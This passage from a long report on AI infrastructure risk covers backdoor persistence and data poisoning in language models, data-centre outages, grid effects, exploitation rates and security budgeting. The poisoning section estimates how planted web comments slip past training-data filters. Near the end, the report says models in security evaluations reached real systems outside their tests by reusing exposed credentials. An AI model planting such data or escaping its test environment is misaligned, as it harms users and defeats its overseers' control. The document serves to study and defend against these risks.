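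In the agent experiment, post-training on clean data unrelated to the backdoor didn't weaken it. In the 4-billion-weight model, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning partly weakened a backdoor in an agent with 7 billion weights. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, and was 44% after subsequent reinforcement learning. A backdoor designed to last kept about 80%.

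Whether a planted behaviour survives post-training also depends on the behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to plant four kinds of behaviour. Gibberish, false beliefs and prompt leaking survived post-training. Obedience to forbidden requests survived less well, perhaps because safety training targets it directly.

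However, false beliefs may fade more in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, again at 0.1%. In a model with 65 million weights, this raised the preference for that company by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, only 2.6 of 19.0 points remained.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, as did *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which planted favourable attitudes to public figures in fine-tuning data for models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. The attack worked for more of the figures on the largest model. The studies differ in what they planted and at which stage of training, so they don't show whether size protects a model. The largest model that any of them pretrained, by Souly and colleagues, had 13 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the model in vLLM's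 example.

### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents straight into the training data. Most of a real attacker's documents would be lost before reaching it. Graf and colleagues estimated this loss for comments posted on other people's websites. They replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters, without posting anything on live sites.

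About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Getting 250 pages into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. Deduplication didn't remove the comments, because it compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

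But this estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Many sites also block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. And some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

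Filters designed to find poisoned data have had mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of images and captions, caught an average of 98.4% of the planted examples in 19 test datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. Three older filters caught between 7% and 47%. If a text filter worked as well as TraceGuard, about four of 250 planted documents would get through, and an attacker would have to plant more than 15,000 to get 250 past the filter.

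Text filters have not come close to ensuring that training data is free of planted material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a set of mathematics problems with 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none of the planted examples, and the best missed more than half. The planted examples looked like ordinary problems and answers, so filters had little to detect. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose stating the link between trigger and command as a fact worked much better for attackers than imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to filter out.

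Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page's comments differently from its main text, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Hu and colleagues doubt that any developer can guarantee clean data. They also recommend checking what an agent is about to do, for example by running it in isolation and asking a person to approve risky commands. This works whatever the trigger is, because the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage.

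### Planted material outside the laboratory

Some people already plant bad data, mostly as a protest against AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one online group got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. That probably wasn't training-data poisoning, since search summaries usually draw on current web pages.

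Better evidence comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which traced the output of three protest tools. Two were tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. The paper found 564 different documents from these kinds of tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, the widely used training dataset that Hu and colleagues used.

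They also ran the tools' output through public filters. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of the tarpits' text that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters evidently test a document's appearance rather than its correctness.

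These findings show that planted material gets into real datasets, but not that it has changed any model. The 564 documents were not written to teach a single trigger, and one page in FineWeb is far below the 100 documents that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had poisoned them by buying expired domains, and found none. A successful backdoor would be harder to spot, because the model would pass ordinary tests until someone used the trigger.

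## Whether data centres and their supplies stay available

Even if the chips, software and training data are sound, an AI service stops when its data centre loses power, cooling or its network connection. Operators prepare for this with redundancy, which means installing spare equipment that can take over when something breaks. Redundancy works well when parts fail one at a time, but it may not help at all in a common-cause failure, where one event disables several safeguards that the designers had assumed were independent.

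### How operators promise availability

A data centre normally runs on grid electricity. If the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries, which last long enough for backup generators to start. Operators usually install spare cooling units too, because the computers soon overheat without cooling.

They also divide a site into parts so that a fault stops only one of them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. It has five buildings with four halls each, and a hall can fail without affecting the others. If every hall holds the same number of GPUs, losing one hall removes 5% of the site's GPUs. But a training run that used the whole site would still stop, because every GPU waits for the others' results. The halls also share the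 same weather, and in summer the cooling equipment sometimes briefly needed more power than Meta had planned for.

Cloud providers extend this idea to whole cities and countries. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of them, divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. When it announced its Bahrain region, Amazon said the zones were far enough apart "to significantly reduce the risk of a single event impacting business continuity." Customers who want more protection can keep a copy in another region, but they pay for the extra storage and servers.

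A service agreement that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A provider that misses the target usually gives customers a credit on their bill, which seldom covers the business they lost. Agreements also commonly exclude events outside the provider's control, such as wars. The percentage therefore determines when the provider owes a credit and doesn't measure how often the service fails.

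### What independence is worth

Suppose a company runs its service at two sites, each down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.001 × 0.001 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 32 seconds a year

Now suppose that 5% of each site's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, such as a faulty update that goes to both at once. The shared downtime is

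0.05 × 0.001 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 26 minutes a year

The remaining independent failures add only about 28 seconds. A shared cause behind one-twentieth of the downtime makes double outages about 50 times as long. A third site would reduce the overlap of independent failures to a small fraction of a second, but it would hardly help if the shared cause affected all three sites, because the 26 minutes would remain.

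The 5% is hard to measure. An average of 26 minutes a year could be one four-hour outage every nine years, so a company could go several years without a double outage and wrongly conclude that its sites were independent. Reports on real outages are a better guide to the shared causes.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in US-EAST-1, AWS's region in Northern Virginia, with DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans, each running in a different zone so that updates would continue if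 a zone failed.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. Meanwhile another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its own outdated one, and the clean-up deleted that plan while it was in use, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. Using three zones did not help, because all three Enactors ran the same flawed code and changed the same records.

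DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside AWS, reports that the disruption lasted over 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected services.

The delay came from services that depended on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, must renew a lease on each of its physical machines every few minutes to be able to start new servers there, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. By the time DynamoDB returned, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted the machines that managed the leases. A backlog of network settings then left new servers without working connections. The backlog also caused some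 healthy equipment to fail automatic health checks, which took it out of service.

Servers that were already running stayed up. A company with a chatbot in the region could have kept it running if the chatbot didn't need the affected services, but for most of the morning the company could not have added servers as demand rose.

Other regions were mostly unaffected, but they still depended partly on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not use one common type of login in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up those users in Virginia. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw in them. AWS already knew that other services depended on DynamoDB. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that also affected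 other services in the region.

### Damage to data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed near one in Bahrain. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces AWS's updates from the time. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

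At first, the zones in the Emirates worked as AWS had promised. Its file-storage service, S3, can keep working after losing one zone completely, and it ran normally after the first zone lost power on 1 March. Less than a day later, a second of the region's three zones failed, and so did many attempts to store or retrieve files. Servers in the remaining zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

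The outage was worse in Bahrain, where a second zone began to fail by 24 March, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), and the whole region eventually went offline. The database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their systems in Bahrain could not run, be moved elsewhere or be used to restore backups. Shivani Tanna of Reuters reported that Amazon suspended billing in both regions and expected repairs to take several months.

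On 15 September AWS announced that some of the data was gone for good, as Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports. What customers lost depended on where they had kept their copies:

| Where a customer kept its data or programs | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only in the first Emirati zone to fail | AWS cannot recover them |
| In S3, spread across the Emirati zones | Worked after one zone failed; frequent errors after two |
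| On running servers in the third Emirati zone | Kept running at first, but customers could not start more |
| In several Bahrain zones and nowhere else | AWS cannot recover them |
| Also in a region outside the war | Customers could restore their services there |

AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand. The design assumed that zones a few kilometres or tens of kilometres apart would rarely fail together. That assumption is reasonable for fires and power cuts, but an enemy can choose to hit several zones.

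Moving to another region did not always help either. On 3 March the software company Kong moved its Middle East service to a backup region, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The backup region was also in the Middle East. By 2 April Kong was reporting an "indefinite outage" because of the loss of AWS data centres there, and it advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States. Customers legally required to keep data in their own country may not be able to move.

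Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. AWS did not say how many customers lost data.

### When data centres leave the grid together

Backup power protects a data centre from grid failures, but it can also endanger the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an example in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, a normal response because many faults clear by themselves.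 This fault persisted, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

The voltage dips lasted only about a third of a second in total, but data centres drawing roughly 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, and most stayed on it for hours. Many had control systems that moved the load to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of the load switched at the third dip.

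Each owner had good reason to protect its computers, and the backup systems worked as designed. But because so many owners on the same grid used similar rules, their loads disconnected at the same time. A grid must balance supply and demand at every moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises the frequency and voltage. In this case the rise was small, and operators corrected it without serious trouble.

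Some data centres have since changed their rules for counting dips. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the example of counting only dips that last more than six cycles of the grid's alternating current, or 0.1 seconds. The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so none of the six would have counted under this rule.

It would not have prevented the largest event of this kind so far, which followed a single fault. On 22 July 2026, another high-voltage line in Northern Virginia failed and the grid's protection correctly disconnected it. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts then switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to switch too. The total load on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly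 4%. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant harm to reliability.

A smaller grid might not cope as well. The Texas grid operator has found that losing 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts of data-centre load at once could destabilise its whole system. A widespread blackout would leave every data centre in the area relying on its own generators and fuel at the same time.

Large data centres can stay connected to the grid through a voltage dip. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site of about 200 megawatts in the western United States that kept running when its voltage fell by half for up to 0.4 seconds. Since August 2026, Texas has required large loads to stay connected through short dips and return to at least 90% of the power they drew before within two seconds. PJM expects national standards on staying connected in 2027.

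Planners mostly use computer models to judge whether a data centre will meet such rules. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a particular data centre that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance, other than those its makers had used to adjust the model. Grid operators are assuming that the models are accurate, which may be true but which nobody has publicly tested.

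### Power swings from training

Training can strain a grid even when nothing has failed. The GPUs in a large run all calculate at the same time, then slow down together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while exchanging results. The drop takes milliseconds, and the cycle repeats every few seconds. A fast gas turbine can change its output by up to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need about 84 seconds to follow one 28-megawatt drop, and the GPUs would go through many more cycles in that time.

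A large grid can absorb one such drop, but repeated swings are more worrying because of resonance. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally sway slightly against one another, often at less than one cycle per second, and a load that rises and falls at the same rate can make the swaying grow. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, studied this effect in simulations of two simplified North American grids.

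Measurements from real grids show that swings in data-centre demand reach the grid, but most of the evidence that training could cause dangerous resonance still comes from simulations. Over a year of measurements, the Virginia utility Dominion recorded data-centre demand rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for an unstable grid. In another case, an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner traced it to the UPS units, not to training.

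Some utilities now set limits. Southern Company allows a site's power to vary by no more than 10 megawatts at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, and 2.5 megawatts at higher frequencies up to 55. An unsmoothed run with swings of 28 megawatts could easily exceed that. Jensen and colleagues compare several ways to smooth the swings:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
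| Extra calculations | GPUs do useless work during pauses to keep power use steady | Wastes energy and fails if the software does |
| Capacitors in the rack | Small electrical stores cover swings of up to about 60 milliseconds | Cannot cover longer pauses |
| Rack batteries under software control | Software tells batteries when to charge or discharge | Detecting a swing can take up to a second |
| One large battery for the site | Smooths the site's total demand at the grid connection | Expensive, and one failure exposes the grid to every swing |
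| Rack batteries with an electrical filter (EasyRider) | Circuits respond directly, without waiting for software | Tested only on a 10-kilowatt prototype |

The amount of energy involved is small. To turn a sudden drop of 28 megawatts into a steady decline over 30 seconds, the batteries would have to absorb

½ × 28 megawatts × 30 seconds = 420 megajoules ≈ 117 kilowatt-hours

That is roughly what a large electric car's battery holds, but absorbing it is difficult because the batteries must start within milliseconds, at 28 megawatts. EasyRider is the researchers' own design, and its performance at full scale has not yet been shown, since modern AI racks draw more than ten times as much power as the prototype.

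### Few suppliers and very large sites

A second site, region or cloud provider adds less protection if it depends on the same suppliers as the first, and in AI it usually does. Nvidia designs most AI accelerators. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading ones, including many that compete with Nvidia's. Almost all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together run most of the public cloud.

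Losing some suppliers would affect data centres much sooner than losing others. A faulty Nvidia driver update could disrupt several clouds within hours. If an earthquake or blockade closed TSMC's factories, chips already in use would keep running, unless someone also shut them down through their firmware. Even if every GPU-related interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had required a new GPU, the cluster would have replaced only about 11% of its GPUs a year at that rate. An operator with enough spares could therefore run for months without deliveries but could not expand, and a new operator could not start.

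Very large sites concentrate risk. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, and some draw this power through a single substation. If that substation failed, the whole campus would depend on backup power, no matter how many separate halls it had.

Concentration also makes it harder to move a service elsewhere after a failure. A plan to restart it in another region assumes that the region has free GPUs. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. If a large region failed, its customers would all look for replacement GPUs at once. A customer can reserve GPUs in advance, but then it pays for expensive chips that may sit idle.

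### Are large operators still more reliable?

A company that leaves the cloud can still have outages. It may have one server room, one grid connection and a few engineers, while AWS has several buildings in each region and specialists on duty all night. Large operators also have the resources to investigate a rare fault and fix it at all their sites. On this view, famous cloud outages give a misleading comparison, because the failure of one company's server room rarely makes the news.

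The October 2025 disruption partly supports this argument. A customer that needed only DynamoDB lost service for just under three hours, or about 0.03% of a year. Many small server rooms probably have more downtime than that. But a customer that had to start new servers throughout the disruption could have lost about 14 hours, or 0.16% of a year.

AWS lists 18 major events between April 2011 and October 2025, or about one every ten months across its whole business. Eleven entries name its US-East region. The list is an incomplete record of reliability because AWS decides which events qualify, promises to keep each summary for only five years, and doesn't include the Gulf strikes. Small operators rarely publish anything comparable, so the claim that large ones have less downtime on average is plausible but poorly documented. The evidence for shared failures is much better, because AWS, NERC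 and PJM have each described them in detail.

Both sides can be right, because moving to a shared cloud can reduce each company's downtime while causing more companies to go down at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own server rooms, each down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each company loses about 44 hours a year, and about five are down at a typical moment. If they all move to a cloud that is down 0.1% of the time, each loses only 8.8 hours a year, but all 1,000 are down together. Their customers may be worse off during those hours because they cannot turn to a competitor. Similarly, a hospital that keeps a second AI service in reserve can lose both at once if they run in the same cloud region.

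InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the October outage led to a public debate about leaving the cloud or using several regions. Using several regions keeps the benefits of a large operator and removes many of the shared causes of failure, but it requires running a second copy. During the outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although the latest changes from Virginia did not all reach them until 2:32 a.m. Pacific time.

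## When doubt is warranted and how far to act on it

Nearly every safeguard against a failed assumption, such as keeping a second copy of a service in another region, costs money every month. Researchers publish new attacks faster than most operators can respond, so operators have to decide which ones matter to them. Vendors, researchers and the people who defend systems day to day give operators different advice.

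### Three views of laboratory attacks

Vendors and operators say that many laboratory attacks need access or skill that real attackers seldom have. DDRop requires opening the server and controlling its hypervisor. One of the GPUThor attacks took about four days of preparation on a single card. Most criminals have no reason to attempt such attacks when they can use a stolen password. Vendors also have to leave some attacks out of scope to make a usable product. Intel excludes attacks like the one by Chuang and colleagues, and stronger encryption would limit how much memory a TEE can protect.

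Figures on exploit code support the vendors. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked exploits for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025, but that attackers used less than 1% of that year's vulnerabilities. Much of the exploit code written by AI did not work. However, the figure for attacks includes only those that somebody noticed, and a distant customer would see no sign of an interposer that quietly records memory traffic.

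Researchers answer that attacks get cheaper. The TEE.fail researchers built their interposer for less than 1% of an earlier cost estimate. Within just over a year, the Toronto group's Rowhammer attacks were producing thousands of times as many bit flips. Attackers have also become quick to use what others publish. In early 2026, an AI agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access tools. According to Greig, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven days.

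Researchers also object to selling a security guarantee after someone has demonstrated an attack that breaks it, even if no criminal has used the attack yet. A customer who believes the guarantee may put data on a server they would otherwise have avoided. This argument is strongest when the vendor advertises more protection than its threat model covers. It does not rule out a narrower guarantee, such as protection from an intruder who has compromised only the hypervisor.

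Practitioners say that most harm comes from known flaws and poor settings. Their best recent evidence is a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out much of an attack. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found none of the exploited weaknesses was new, and said nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice."

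The NCSC also described these frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so its sample probably leaves out quieter attacks. The statement is good evidence about what most organisations face, but much weaker evidence about what a government might do to steal frontier weights.

Attacks on AI products fit the practitioners' view. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 28 flaws in these products that attackers were known to exploit, including flaws in AI gateways and tools for building models. Intruders who exploited Langflow stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Garrity works for VulnCheck, whose list would miss a hardware attack that left no trace.

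### How many published flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, with estimates ranging from under 1% to about 6%. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) combined reports from several organisations that monitor attacks. It found exploitation activity between July 2016 and December 2022 against 12,243 (6.4%) of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* also found about 6%, among 237,687 flaws. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites an estimate of 2%.

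Garrity's figure for the first half of 2026 is even lower. The 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in those six months equaled 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. This ratio is not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use, because many of the 495 were older and attackers may still exploit the new ones.

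The estimates also depend on who is counting. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports 1,513 entries on the list of exploited flaws kept by the US agency CISA and 4,599 on VulnCheck's. Even an exploited flaw usually affects few organisations. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten. The share of all published flaws that spread so widely is therefore below

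0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3%

AI has so far increased discoveries more than known exploitation. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's threat research unit Talos, reports that published CVEs rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories in October 2026, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws by then, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Attackers do not seem to favor flaws found by AI over others. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found by AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%).

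Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. The count of exploited flaws may still be catching up, because CISA adds a flaw to its list only after it has evidence of an attack. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the list by 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as recently as 3 November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. The NCSC made its statement about AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

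A low rate can still mean many dangerous flaws. According to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026), the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, and 1% of that is 1,000. The rates also leave out anything without a CVE, such as GPUThor or a server connected to the wrong network.

Even when few flaws are exploited, operators may have little time to respond to those that are. In Garrity's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, cites an average of three days for high-severity flaws from the security company Rapid7. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but an operator with a server on the internet should plan for the shorter one.

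### Questions to ask of an assumption

Average rates are little help in judging whether an assumption holds in a given system. An operator can start by checking whether the assumption's threat model includes the attackers the operator faces. BlueField's default mode trusts the server's administrator, which is reasonable in a company's own data centre but wrong in a cloud that rents out whole servers. This check can also rule out a threat. A company that has a GPU to itself does not need to guard against a Rowhammer attack by another tenant, though it still has to keep hostile code out of its own software.

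How much to doubt a security assumption depends partly on whether anyone independent has tested it, and with what access. Vendors can be wrong about their own products, as AMD was about timing flaws in its Zen 5 processors. Access matters because outsiders may be unable to examine a mechanism that the vendor keeps secret, such as the way Intel's TDX protects the routing of memory traffic. If no one has published an attack on such a mechanism, that is weak evidence that it is sound.

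A clean record is worth more if someone would notice a failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that thieves copy a company's weights, and that the company would notice one theft in five. The chance of five years without an alarm is

(1 − 0.1 × 0.2)^5 = 0.98^5 ≈ 90%

The company would probably have a clean record despite a serious risk of theft. If it could detect nine thefts in ten, the chance of five years with no detected theft would fall to about 62%, so a clean record would be more reassuring. Unlike a power failure, which a data centre's owner will always notice, a theft can go undetected, so doubts about confidentiality deserve more attention than a lack of known incidents suggests.

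Operators should also ask what else depends on the assumption. An attacker who gets hold of an Intel attestation key, a management controller or a gateway such as LiteLLM can then compromise many other systems. Guarding one of these carefully can do more good than guarding several components that each affect only one program.

Finally, how far to act depends on whether someone has already broken the last defence. At several GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues escaped from their container but were still inside a virtual machine, so those providers needed to patch the container software but had time to do it. On the RTX A6000, researchers have defeated both ECC and the IOMMU, so an operator should stop sharing that card between strangers or accept the risk knowingly.

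### Matching defences to attackers

AI developers need a way to say which attackers their defences should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels. Each level should stop most attacks by a more capable group than the level before, with capability defined partly by the group's budget for a single operation.

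| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
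| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

The levels help operators decide which assumptions to examine. A company aiming for SL2 can usually assume that nobody will open its servers, and should concentrate on logins and updates. At SL3, the attacker could be the technician who opens the server, so an interposer built from $159 worth of parts becomes a realistic threat. A company aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to question whether its chips and firmware are genuine, because a state could tamper with hardware during delivery or pressure a supplier.

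It is hard to say exactly which security levels AI developers meet in 2026, because that depends on details of staff access, networks and buildings that they have good reason to keep private. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4. The measures were meant to stop organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. This goal is close to SL3 but falls short of it on insiders. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was still a proposal in 2026.

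Incidents in the summer of 2026 give reason for caution about developers' security. During security evaluations, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents involved only the test environments and the systems the models reached, so they do not show that anyone could have stolen the developers' weights. But neither the incidents nor Anthropic's stated goal supports placing any of these companies at SL4 or SL5.

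RAND's levels may also need updating, because they measure attackers by skilled people, time and money, and AI can now supply some of the skill. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the NCSC reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test network contained no deliberately planted flaw. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that one model got in on every run, and that the NCSC considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. A criminal with a small budget may soon be able to mount attacks that RAND expected only from a larger group.

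### Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price

A safeguard is worth buying when the probability of loss it removes, times the size of the loss, exceeds its cost. If p is the chance of a loss each year without the safeguard, q is the chance with it, L is the loss and C is the yearly cost, the rule is

(p − q) × L > C

Imagine a small firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on one rented accelerator. All the numbers in this example and the next are invented. A break-in would cost the firm $200,000. Requiring a login and installing updates promptly would cost $3,000 a year in staff time and cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is

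(0.10 − 0.02) × $200,000 = $16,000

so the firm should do it. It could also pay an extra $10,000 a year for a server that it shares with nobody, to prevent a Rowhammer attack by another tenant. If this removes a risk of 0.1%, it saves only $200 a year on average, and the firm should keep its money.

Now imagine a laboratory whose frontier weights would cost it $2 billion if thieves copied them. Putting the servers in tamper-resistant enclosures would cost $15 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 1.5% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

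(0.015 − 0.005) × $2,000,000,000 = $20 million

so the laboratory should buy the enclosures. It would be foolish for the small firm to do the same, even if both use the same model of server with the same flaw.

Dividing a safeguard's cost by the possible loss gives the reduction in probability at which it breaks even. For the firm's unshared server, that is $10,000 / $200,000, or 5 percentage points. The firm's estimate of 0.1 points could be 50 times too low before the decision changed, so a rough guess is enough. The laboratory estimates that its enclosures reduce the probability by 1 percentage point, and they break even at 0.75. If the true reduction were 0.7, they would not be worth buying. The laboratory therefore needs a more accurate estimate than anyone can provide.

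### Where the rule fails

Estimating these probabilities is difficult even for published software flaws, where there is a lot of data. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked at flaws that attackers exploited and that CISA later listed. Fewer than 20% had scored above 50% before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score before the first known exploitation.

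There is far less data on thefts of frontier weights. By the rule of three, even 20 years without a theft would rule out only rates above about 15% a year, which is too imprecise to show whether the laboratory's enclosures remove more or less than 0.75%. As Herley's argument implies, no later observation could show that the enclosures were unnecessary. The laboratory has to rely on judgement, but it can at least write down its estimates and review them when the price of an attack changes.

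The rule can also mislead when attackers adapt. Suppose the laboratory's thief has a 1.5% chance of success by tampering with a server and a 1.3% chance by bribing an employee, and will choose whichever is more likely to work. If the laboratory buys only the enclosures, the thief turns to bribery. The risk then falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $4 million, but the enclosures cost $15 million. If the laboratory instead spends $3 million a year on requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, the thief tampers with a server and the risk does not fall.

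Neither safeguard is worth buying alone. But if both together reduce the risk to 0.5%, they save $20 million a year and cost $18 million. A laboratory that judged each safeguard separately would reject both and stay exposed. Laboratories therefore have to compare whole sets of defences, starting with defences for the routes that their most likely attackers would find easiest.

An average loss also doesn't show how large the loss could be in a bad year. A $200,000 break-in might bankrupt the small firm, so it could sensibly pay more than the expected saving to avoid one, just as people buy insurance. And L usually includes only the buyer's own loss. If criminals used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear much of the loss, so a laboratory that counted only its own losses would spend too little on security.

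### What layers add

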